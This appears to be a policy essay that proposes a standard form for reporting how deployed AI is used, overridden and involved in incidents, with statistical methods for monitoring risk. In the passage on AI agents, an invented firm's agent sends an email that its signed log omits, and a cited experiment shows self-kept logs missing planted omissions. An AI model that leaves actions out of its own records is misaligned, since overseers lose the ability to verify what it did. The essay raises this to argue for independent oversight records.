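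The law gives companies mixed incentives to disclose. Investors generally cannot sue over pure silence under the main US antifraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company takes a greater risk if it describes something that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of its users' data this way. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise saying as little as possible in a filing about any particular AI system.

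Companies change their AI after incidents, but the clearest examples followed outside pressure. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after the crash that ended its driverless service. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. There is little reason to credit annual report disclosures for either change.

The difference between the mine safety and hacking disclosures probably comes from what companies had to report. Mine owners report the number of serious violations and deaths at each mine, and a manager can reduce those numbers only by making the mine safer or by hiding violations or deaths. A company required to warn about hацking or AI risks can comply by copying last year's paragraph. The SEC has declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure rules and continues to rely on financial materiality.

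## What the reporting systems share, and a form drawn from them

Companies can usually describe their use of AI in words, whereas US mine owners must report numbers. The table shows which facts about AI each reporting system collects, who reads them and what outside checks exist.

| System | Tasks | Volumes | Overrides or reversals | Incidents | Reader | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
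| US agency inventories | Yes | Rough user numbers, office tools only | No | No | White House budget office, public | Auditors; records from a lawsuit |
| UK register of algorithms | Yes | In words | In words | No | Public | Official evaluation, findings unpublished |
| London police face scans | Yes | Faces scanned, alerts | Only alerts that led to no action | False alerts | Public | Laboratory tests of the software |
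| EU platform moderation | Type of violation | Content restrictions | Reversals after complaints | No | Users, European Commission, public | Researchers; outside dispute bodies |
| US driverless cars | Yes | Test miles; Waymo's driverless miles | Test drivers' takeovers, now dropped | Crashes | Regulators, public | Insurance claims |
| US medical devices | Device named | No | No | Deaths, injuries, malfunctions | Manufacturer, FDA, public | Comparison with recalls |
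| New York City hiring audits | Yes | Selection rates by group | No | No | Applicants, public | State auditors |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties (postponed) | Public bodies' uses | Planned frequency | No | Serious incidents | Developers, authorities, partly the public | Separate report from the developer |
| Company filings | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | Investors | Comparison with incident databases |
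| Public incident databases | Yes | No | No | Mostly from the news | Public | Editors, at two of the three |

### Common facts, rare facts and who decides

Nearly every reporting system covers the tasks AI is used for, which an organization can describe once without measuring anything. Far fewer cover the volume of use. The London police and the platforms publish volumes regularly, and Waymo does so voluntarily. Medical device reports and company filings don't include them, so readers can't calculate incident rates from those documents.

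No system in the table still collects data on staff overriding the AI. California's count of test drivers' takeovers came closest, but the state has replaced it with other measures. Platforms and US health insurers report how often they reverse decisions after complaints, but neither group separates the AI's mistakes from people's. Incident reporting is strongest for physical harm. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit or a job interview because of AI will probably not show up in any of these systems.

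Organizations often decide for themselves whether they must report. A US agency judges whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, a New York employer judges how heavily it relies on a score, and a listed company judges what matters to investors. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer's view of whether its system is high-risk largely determines whether it counts as high-risk for its customers. The rules for reporting crashes and content removals leave less room for judgment. A car company must report a crash if the driving system was on shortly beforehand, whatever the company thinks of the system's role. These rules also produce some of the most useful figures, so a new form should have similarly plain triggers for reporting.

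Outsiders who compared an organization's report with a second source often found a discrepancy. Records from a lawsuit listed more AI tools at ICE than the agency's public inventory did, and Instagram's two official counts of account terminations did not match. Insurance claims, however, support Waymo's finding that its cars cause fewer injuries.

### A form with six fields

An organization would complete the proposed form below for each use case in which AI contributes to a decision about a person or could physically injure someone. "Contributes" is deliberately broader than "principal basis", so an organization could not avoid the form by saying its staff also look at the case.

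| Field | Definition | Unit | Period | Reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and role in the decision | What the AI does, and whether it decides, recommends or only sorts cases | One use case | At the report date | Public | People can learn where AI affects them |
| System and version | Product, vendor and every version used | Version, with dates | Past year | Public, developer | Readers can connect faults at different organizations |
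| Uses and people affected | Cases the AI handled, cases it should have handled but didn't, and people affected | Cases; people | Past year, by quarter | Public | Supplies the denominator and reveals gaps in coverage |
| Overrides and reversals | Outputs that staff rejected or changed before they took effect, and decisions undone afterwards | Outputs, beside the number reviewed; decisions, beside the number appealed | Past year, by quarter | Public | Shows how often people disagree with the AI |
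| Incidents and near misses | Events that led to harm, by severity, and errors that passed the planned review but did no harm | Events; people harmed | Past year; serious harm within days | Totals public; details to regulator and developer | Others can prevent the same failure |
| Changes since the last report | New versions, settings, data or tasks, and uses that ended | Dated changes | Since the last report | Public, developer | Helps explain a jump in the other figures |

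Organizations should report the number of outputs reviewed alongside the number of overrides, because staff can reject only what they review. If an AI produces 10,000 outputs and staff review 500 and reject 50, they reject 10% of the outputs they review but 0.5% of the total. A reader who saw only the 0.5% figure might think the AI was almost always right.

The form also needs a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures with the same cause are one incident or many. Under this form, an organization would count them as one incident and report the number of people harmed separately. A faulty update that delays treatment for 30 patients would be one incident with 30 people harmed. Each entry would also include the dates the incident happened and was discovered.

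The form defines near misses more narrowly than usual, as errors that got past the planned review but did no harm, perhaps because another department happened to notice them. If near misses included every mistake that a reviewer caught, most would already be reported as overrides.

As in Sidhu and colleagues' template, the organization should mark each number as known, estimated or unknown.

The public version should contain all the totals, the vendor's name and the dates of changes. Descriptions of individual incidents should go only to the regulator and the developer, because they could identify patients or employees. A bank should give its fraud thresholds only to the regulator. Figures on individual employees' overrides should stay inside the organization, for reasons explained in the discussion of gaming below.

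### A lighter version

The one-page *AI transparency for deployers checklist* from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) covers why organizations use AI, how they monitor it, what risks they have found and how people can complain. It doesn't cover counts of uses, overrides or incidents.

For low-risk uses, such as drafting routine emails, one line a year would be enough. It would list the tool, the vendor, a rough range for the number of users, and any incidents. A large company could put all its office tools on one page.

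Small organizations need a different concession, because a letting agency with six employees can use AI to turn away hundreds of applicants. It should report the same kinds of facts as a large landlord, but once a year and without quarterly figures. It could get the volume from its vendor, and it could leave out overrides if its software doesn't count them. It should still report how many decisions it reversed and how many people it harmed, because there will usually be few enough to count by hand.

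### What organizations must log

An organization can complete the form only if it has kept suitable records of individual cases.

| Log entry for each case | Field it supports |
|---|---|
| Case number and date | Uses and people affected |
| Whether the AI handled the case and, if not, why | Uses and people affected |
| Version and settings | System and version; changes |
| The AI's output | Overrides |
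| Who reviewed it, what they decided and why | Overrides |
| Any later appeal, correction or harm | Reversals; incidents and near misses |

The second entry is easy to forget because software can't log a case it never receives. To find those cases, the organization must compare its own list of cases with the AI's. Vendors can help when the software receives a case but can't process it. Guidance from the American College of Radiology (ACR) encourages vendors to tell customers when a tool rejects a scan and why, such as poor image quality.

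Overrides are harder to count when staff can read an output without clicking on anything. The college's registry, Assess-AI, instead compares the AI's output with the radiologists' written reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from these reports, and the college calls them a "surrogate ground truth" because the model can misread a report. A disagreement is not always an override, since a radiologist who never saw the AI's result cannot have rejected it. An organization should therefore state which of the two it counted.

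Knowing whether people changed their minds is even better. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for prostate biopsies, recommends recording whether pathologists changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion, and why they accepted or rejected it. These records would let a hospital distinguish a pathologist who already agreed with the AI from one who switched to its answer, perhaps wrongly.

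Vendors may soon build more of this into their products. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes a draft international standard under which AI systems would log human interventions as well as routine operation and automated checks. The standard was still a draft in September 2026.

Requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined one statement from each of 25 platforms in the EU's moderation database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Brandes also tested his own format for decision records, and its automatic check accepted a record with all 19 fields for explaining the decision left blank. Staff who handle many cases should probably choose from a short list of reasons, with a text box for anything unusual, and somebody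 should read a random sample.

Organizations must also keep their logs long enough to compile the figures they report. A deployer that compiled its figures once a year but kept logs only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum could find half the year's logs gone. It could avoid this by saving monthly totals, but it would still need the case numbers to connect decisions with later appeals.

### Three hard cases

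**A general chatbot.** Suppose a city gives 3,000 employees a chatbot, and they use it for hundreds of tasks. Listing every task would be impractical, but a single entry for "general assistance" would hide the important ones.

Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports how the US National Archives answered a similar question about which chatbot material agencies must keep. Agencies should keep AI material as a record if they rely on it in decisions, use it for official business, circulate it or add it to an agency system. They can discard material such as unused query results and private meeting notes.

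Whether staff rely on AI in decisions is a good test for a public report, while "official business" would include too much. The city could report the chatbot on the lighter version of the form, with the number of active users and conversations, and complete the full form for any task that contributes to decisions about people. If 12 caseworkers use the chatbot to summarize benefit appeals, that is a separate use case, even though the software is the same.

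The city would have to survey staff to find these tasks, or tell staff and then sort a sample of their conversations by subject. It should leave overrides blank in the chatbot's general entry, because an employee who asks for three drafts of an email and sends the third has not overruled the AI in any useful sense.

An AI agent might send emails, change records and make payments without a person reviewing each step. The natural way to measure the volume of its use is to count the actions that affect something outside the agent, such as emails sent or payments made. The agent's own log is not enough to establish that count.

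Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The agent's digitally signed log shows three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server shows four. The signature can help show that the three entries are genuine, but it cannot reveal an email that the agent never logged. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. An organization should therefore count an agent's actions from a second record, such as the mail server's or the bank's.

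The form should also count approvals separately from actions. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 emails, and staff approve 1,500 of them in 30 batches. The organization should report 30 approvals covering 1,500 emails, and 500 emails sent without approval, because "staff approved 1,500 emails" suggests 1,500 separate checks. Zhao considers batch approval acceptable if the record shows exactly which actions it covers. Requiring separate approval for every action may lead people to click "yes" without thinking.

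When nobody reviews an agent's actions in advance, there are no overrides to count, so the organization can instead report how often staff stopped the agent or undid one of its actions. It should also check a random sample of those actions. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests such checks for AI that clears X-rays without a radiologist, because there is no longer a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. A firm whose staff examined 100 random actions in a month and found three mistakes could report both numbers.

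**A feature the vendor switched on.** Suppose a clinic's records software starts drafting replies to patients on May 1, after an automatic update. The clinic didn't ask for this feature and doesn't notice it until June 20. The clinic should enter both dates under "changes" and ask the vendor how many drafts its staff sent between those dates. If the vendor doesn't answer, the clinic should mark the volume as unknown.

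The clinic could not have reported the feature before it knew about it, but it can make such surprises less likely. ACR guidance says that manufacturers should notify customers before they deploy new versions. The clinic could require this notice in its contract, and also require that new AI features start switched off. It could also check the software's settings every quarter, because a notice can easily go to somebody who has left.

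### An invented hospital's report

The table shows the form completed for an invented hospital. All the figures are invented, and none is an estimate of how real tools perform.

| Field | Entry for the year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task and role in the decision | Marks each head scan "bleed" or "no bleed". A radiologist sees the result, reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. |
| System and version | A commercial scan-reading tool, version 4.1 until September 14, then version 4.2 |
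| Uses and people affected | 40,000 scans analyzed (known); 900 eligible scans not analyzed (known); 31,000 patients (estimated) |
| Overrides and reversals | 4,800 overrides among 40,000 results reviewed (known); diagnoses corrected later (unknown) |
| Incidents and near misses | 5 incidents, affecting 5 patients, none with serious harm (known); near misses (unknown) |
| Changes since the last report | New version on September 14; a second emergency department began sending scans on November 3 |

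The hospital counted overrides by comparing each result with the radiologist's signed report. It would publish everything in the table and send the vendor and regulator an account of each of the five incidents, including which version was running. It would also give them the reasons for the 900 missed scans, because the cause might be a fault that other hospitals share.

The two "unknown" entries are also useful. The hospital admits it doesn't know how many diagnoses its radiologists later corrected, and readers can check next year whether it has started counting.

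Assess-AI is the closest existing arrangement to the proposed form. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026. They submit details of the scans, the AI's results, patient demographics and the text of radiologists' reports. These data can show where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, but usually not whether a patient was harmed. Outsiders would learn more from the proposed form, because its totals are public.

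### Objections: cost, gaming and legal exposure

Many organizations have at least some of the necessary records, which partly answers the simplest objection to reporting, its cost. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organizations automatically recorded information about the system, although 47% also reported keeping some records by hand. The researchers recruited people with software experience, so other organizations are probably less well prepared.

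Outside help might cost a hospital about what Assess-AI charges, which is $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the numbers of radiologists and locations, plus $500 to join the college's registries. Staff time could cost more. If choosing a reason for an override takes 20 seconds, the invented hospital's radiologists would spend about 27 hours a year on it. That seems reasonable for a tool that reads 40,000 scans but not for one that reads 200, so a hospital with few scans could record reasons for only a sample.

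Gaming is a more serious problem. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 23 people said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. Automatic checks offer limited protection, because a false record can be complete and consistent. Brandes constructed a false record that made a disputed decision appear unanimous, and it passed every check.

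The number of overrides would be especially easy to manipulate if managers treated a low number as success, because they could discourage staff from disagreeing with the AI. That would defeat the purpose of human review. Some radiologists already worry about this, and Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that people at a European conference asked whether a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, replied that the trend matters more than any single case. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is the problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is sensible, but it won't reassure a radiologist who is the only one to notice a real fault.

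The form should therefore have no target for overrides, and managers should not use individual figures to decide pay or discipline. An outside reviewer could compare a random sample of the reported cases with records that the reporting department doesn't control. This would not catch every false report, but it would make large-scale falsification much riskier. Without the form, an organization can hide its failures by not reporting them.

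The strongest objection to reporting is that it invites lawsuits. If a hospital publishes five incidents, lawyers can use them as leads. Chappidi and colleagues found that 16% of respondents' organizations had to record information they would prefer not to, and fear of lawsuits would give many more organizations a reason to keep poor logs.

Much of the legal risk in reporting comes from the confidential accounts of incidents, because public totals contain little about any one patient's case. Legislators could bar courts from using those accounts as evidence of fault, provided the organization filed them promptly and honestly. The underlying logs and medical records should remain available to patients who sue, because otherwise a hospital could keep damaging evidence out of court by copying it into a report.

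Until legislators provide such protection, a hospital that reports voluntarily takes a risk. Hospitals with good results would be the most willing to take it, so the published figures would make AI look safer than it is. For uses with serious consequences, the form should therefore be compulsory and come with legal protection from the start.

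## Using reported figures to monitor risk

The invented hospital's report lists 40,000 scans, a 12% override rate and five incidents, none involving serious harm. A regulator can learn a little from these figures alone, but much more by comparing them with the hospital's figures for other years and with those of other hospitals that use the same tool.

### What a year without serious harm shows

A year with no cases of serious harm does not prove that the tool is harmless. If the tool contributed to serious harm once in every 20,000 scans, the hospital would expect two cases a year among its 40,000 scans, but would have none in about 14% of years. The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, which is 3 divided by the number of uses. For 40,000 scans, that is 7.5 per 100,000.

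If each scan independently has a small probability *p* of leading to serious harm, the probability of no serious harm in *n* scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. The 3 comes from setting this to 5%, which makes *n* times *p* about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a year without serious harm would happen less than 5% of the time.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three but tells readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If the hospital would notice only half of all serious harm, the limit doubles to 15 per 100,000. The limit is also higher for the patients whom a missed bleed could harm. If 4,000 of the scans show a bleed, the limit for those patients is 3 ÷ 4,000, or 75 per 100,000.

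Vaccine trials can also miss rare harms. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) describes two vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Trials of at least 60,000 infants for each vaccine found no sign that it caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Monitoring after launch found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in some countries.

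The hospital's five lesser incidents amount to 12.5 per 100,000 scans, but a hospital with a true rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000 could easily have reported five. The report also can't show whether patients are better off with the tool, because it doesn't count the bleeds that the tool helped radiologists find sooner.

### Five incidents one year, eleven the next

Suppose the hospital reports 11 incidents the following year, again from 40,000 scans. If its long-run average is five a year, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 1.4% of years, which is unusual enough to investigate.

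The 1.4% figure assumes that the regulator knows the average. If it has only the previous year's report, it can't rule out that the count of five was low by chance. If the risk was the same in both years, each of the 16 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, and 11 or more would fall in the second year about 10.5% of the time. The regulator therefore needs several years of reports, or reports from similar hospitals, before it can treat the rise as strong evidence that the risk has increased.

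A *control limit* is a value, set in advance, beyond which somebody must investigate. The table compares the effects of different limits if 1,000 hospitals each averaged five incidents a year, and if the risk at all of them then doubled.

| Investigate at | Alarms if the risk is unchanged | Alarms if the risk has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more incidents | 32 | 542 |
| 11 or more | 14 | 417 |
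| 13 or more | 2 | 208 |

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more of the hospitals with a real problem. Many control charts set the limit three standard deviations above the average. Here that limit is 11.7, so 11 incidents would not trigger an alarm.

Most alarms will be false if real problems are rare. If the risk has doubled at only ten of the 1,000 hospitals, a limit of 11 produces about 14 false alarms and four real ones. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which pools records from US health plans with about nine million members, produced ten signals in three years. Nine were spurious, and one led to a change in national vaccination policy. Besides chance, the causes of the false signals included inaccurate background rates, unsuitable comparison groups and changes in how doctors coded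 diagnoses.

More frequent checks also cause more false alarms. A hospital that makes 12 monthly checks, each with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, has about a 16% chance of at least one during the year. The Datalink checks its data weekly, so it uses sequential tests, which account for repeated checks. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, Davis (2013) recalls that an early version produced contradictory results about one vaccine, depending on whether researchers had set it to look for a 20% rise in risk or a doubling. The researchers replaced it with a test that estimates the size of the rise from the data.

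Another method, the CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations over time and can detect a gradual decline. *KAISEN* (2026) tested one on clinical risk models in 48 runs, each with a deliberate change partway through. Doubling the alarm threshold reduced the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to three and the number of changes detected from 41 to 38, but it roughly doubled the average delay before detection. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) suggests waiting for another sample when a result is borderline, which is sensible for a slight rise in minor delays but not for a rise in deaths.

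### Overrides fall from 12% to 4%

Suppose the hospital's override rate also drops, from 12% to 4%. The vendor may have improved the tool, or radiologists may have stopped checking its output carefully. The hospital may be scanning easier cases, perhaps because a second emergency department joined. It may also have changed how it counts overrides. The form's quarterly figures and dated changes offer a first clue, because a sudden drop in the week of an update suggests that the update caused it.

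Blind re-review can separate these causes. The hospital randomly selects scans from before and after the drop, and radiologists read them without seeing the tool's results or the original reports. The table shows what they might find.

| Situation | Tool's results that are wrong | Signed reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 12% | 2% |
| Better tool | 4% | 2% |
| Less careful checking | 12% | At least 8% |
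| Easier cases | 4% overall, 12% on scans like the earlier ones | 2% |
| Different counting | 12% | 2% |

If the method of counting disagreements changed, the signed reports will still differ from the tool's results on about 12% of the sampled scans, even though the hospital recorded only 4%.

A sample of 300 scans from each period would usually be enough. In the later sample, the re-readers would expect to find about six wrong reports if the tool had improved, but at least 24 if checking had become careless. At five minutes a scan, reading all 600 would take 50 hours. The sample would be less useful for measuring missed bleeds, since only about 30 of each 300 scans would show a bleed. The hospital could add scans from patients later diagnosed with one.

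A comparison group can also help explain why a reported figure changed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that shows clinicians a red alert when it detects a possible problem. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert outstanding, whether or not the clinician had the tool. After the clinics improved the tool and actively encouraged its use, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. If the patients had just been easier to treat, both figures would probably have fallen, so the drop is good evidence that clinicians had begun to act on the alerts.

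### Estimating the errors nobody reported

A regulator can sometimes estimate how many errors went unreported by comparing two incomplete lists of errors. If hospital staff in a region report 60 errors by a tool, patients report 40, and 12 errors are on both lists, the regulator knows of 88 different errors.

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap to estimate the total. Staff reported 12 of the 40 errors on the patients' list, or 30%. If staff also reported 30% of all errors, their 60 reports imply a total of 200:

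total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

About 112 errors would then be on neither list. The estimated total number of errors is rough because it depends on only 12 matches between the lists. A standard correction for small numbers lowers that total to 191, with a 95% range of about 120 to 265.

The method assumes that an error on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false because staff and patients are both more likely to notice obvious errors. Suppose there are 100 obvious errors and 400 subtle ones. Staff report 40 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, while patients report 30 and 10. The lists would share about 12 obvious errors and probably no subtle ones. The regulator would see the same 60, 40 and 12 as before and estimate 200 errors when there were 500. The estimate can also be too high, for example if patients don't complain about errors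 that staff have already reported.

Readers may be unable to tell from the figures that the assumption is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied a version of the method to three incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions. When records went missing at random, about 95% of the estimated ranges contained the true total. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could never record, only 19% of the ranges contained it, although they were barely wider.

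It helps to use lists whose cases were found in different ways. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults* combined a system that depended on doctors ordering a test with one that looked for patients regardless of what doctors ordered. For an AI tool, the best second list would come from blind re-review of a random sample. If reviewers found 20 errors and staff had already reported 6 of them, the regulator could estimate that staff report about 30% of errors, without having to assume that patients and staff notice different things.

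Careful matching is also essential. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared reports at 14 Dutch hospitals with a review of patients' records. Researchers first matched 422 reports to the records by patient, but two entries about the same patient can describe different events. In the regional example, if six of the 12 matches were wrong, the estimate should be 400 instead of 200.

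Public health researchers have used the method to check the US system for voluntarily reporting health problems after vaccination. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) compared the system's reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination with cases from two other studies, and estimated that the system had received reports of 47% of such cases.

### When more reports mean better reporting

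The rise from five reported incidents to 11 may not mean that more patients were harmed. If the tool contributed to 20 incidents each year, staff might have recognized five in the first year and 11 in the second, after the hospital trained them. The true number could even have fallen from 20 to 15 while the reported number more than doubled.

When researchers tested the Datalink's methods on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, contrary to earlier studies. Davis attributes this mostly to health plans getting better at recording seizures. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

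The regulator can look at the severity of the additional incidents. Staff are less likely to overlook a death than a short delay, so a rise only in minor incidents suggests better reporting, while a rise in deaths is harder to explain that way. The regulator can also repeat the blind re-review each year with the same method, since the results don't depend on how willing staff are to report.

Counts taken from the news are even harder to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of driverless car incidents with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. The database's count was flat while its rate per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was small enough that it could have been chance.

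### Pooling reports from many hospitals

Suppose version 4.2 of the scan-reading tool has a fault that makes it miss bleeds in patients with a certain metal implant. The fault causes one miss in every 100,000 scans, and 50 hospitals each run 40,000 scans a year. In a typical year, about 34 of the hospitals would have no such misses, 13 would have one and three would have more. Nearly all the hospitals that had a miss would have good reason to think it was bad luck.

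A regulator that received all 50 reports would see about 20 misses in two million scans. If 50 similar hospitals still using version 4.1 reported only two misses, the regulator would have good reason to suspect the new version, 4.2. Even if hospitals noticed only 30% of the misses, the regulator would see about six from users of version 4.2 and probably one or none from the others. It could make this comparison only if every report stated the version.

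The United States discovered a rare side effect of an earlier rotavirus vaccine in this way. In 1999, less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, 15 reports of intussusception led to its suspension. According to Yen and colleagues, researchers later estimated one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. A doctor who vaccinated 200 infants a year would have expected to see one extra case in 50 years. The national system probably missed about half the cases but still received enough reports to detect the problem.

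Pooling data can also reveal a small increase in a common problem. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance Of Medical-Device Safety*, monitored a device that seals the artery after a heart procedure. Among 73,124 patients who received it, 1.2% had a complication involving a blood vessel, compared with 0.8% for alternative devices. A hospital that treated 200 such patients a year would see two or three complications instead of one or two. The pooled data produced the first alerts within a year of monitoring.

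Reports without usage figures can still help detect a new fault. *Indication-Specific Adverse Events and Temporal Trends of Lumen-Apposing Metal Stents* found an 11-fold rise in reports to the FDA of one kind of stent failure, and the manufacturer issued a recall at about the same time. But according to the paper, calculating the absolute risk would require a registry with complete records.

Adding up error figures from all hospitals can make a new version seem worse than it is if the hospitals that update first also look hardest for errors. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that simply adding up results from different studies can reverse the apparent effect of a drug. The regulator should therefore compare each hospital's figures before and after its own update, then combine the differences.

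Hospitals could support this without handing over patients' records. The Datalink's health plans keep patient records behind their own firewalls and send weekly counts with only five to ten variables. For each version of an AI tool, a hospital could send the number of scans, overrides and incidents.

### Proposals for monitoring AI

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. A hospital can tell from its own records that its patients are getting older, but it needs correct diagnoses to compare with the tool's output before it can tell whether the tool is getting worse. It could therefore test for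 changes in the data every week and test performance on a small sample.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data after release, but does not specify how. They propose starting with a precise question, such as how many patients with a bleed go home undiagnosed each year after an AI tool reads their scans. The analyst then estimates the trends in use and in harm per use. If both are rising, the risk is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. The risk is "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. When the evidence is too weak to tell, the analyst should call the trend unclassifiable.

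Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a government reporting system for AI begin with a narrow set of harms, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones. They also recommend passing reports to agencies with expertise in the relevant field. The agencies would need staff to read the reports, and the cost could be substantial. The comparable US system for cyberattacks will cost an estimated several billion dollars over ten years.

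### Acting on a signal

A regulator that sees 20 misses with version 4.2 should first check for duplicate reports, wrong scan totals and changes in definitions. The developer can then rerun the same cases, which vaccine makers cannot do. If version 4.1 detects the 20 missed bleeds, the update probably caused the misses. The developer should also run both versions on a random set of bleeds, because version 4.1 may miss some that version 4.2 detects.

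While this work continues, the developer can warn every hospital not to rely on the tool for patients with the implant. If the tests confirm the fault, the developer can restore version 4.1 or release a correction. If it refuses, the regulator can suspend version 4.2. The hospitals should keep reporting to show whether the correction worked.

Regulators can act too late or too drastically. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the US market until 2004, although some researchers argue that its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier. The withdrawal of the first rotavirus vaccine in the US led some developing countries to decline to test it, although the disease was killing many more children there and the benefits might have outweighed the risk. A temporary warning about one group of patients is often a good compromise, because the developer can withdraw it if the suspected risk turns out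 not to be real.

### Figures that become targets

The proposed form sets no target for overrides because a figure becomes less reliable when managers reward or punish people for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If a hospital orders radiologists to keep overrides below 5% while its tool is still wrong on 12% of scans, they must either accept errors on more than 7% of scans (over 2,800 a year) or falsify the records. Test drivers had a similar incentive to delay taking over from driverless cars.

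Incident counts can become distorted in the same way. If a regulator fined every hospital with 11 or more incidents, a hospital that already had ten would be tempted to record the next one as a near miss. The regulator might detect this. Among 1,000 hospitals that average five incidents, about 18 would have exactly ten by chance, and about eight would have exactly 11. If 40 reported ten and none reported 11, some hospitals would almost certainly be hiding incidents.

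When a hospital's figures cross a control limit, the regulator should investigate rather than impose an automatic fine. It could reserve penalties for hospitals that conceal incidents or fail to fix a known fault. The regulator should also select the scans for blind re-review, because a hospital that wanted a good result could pick the easy ones.
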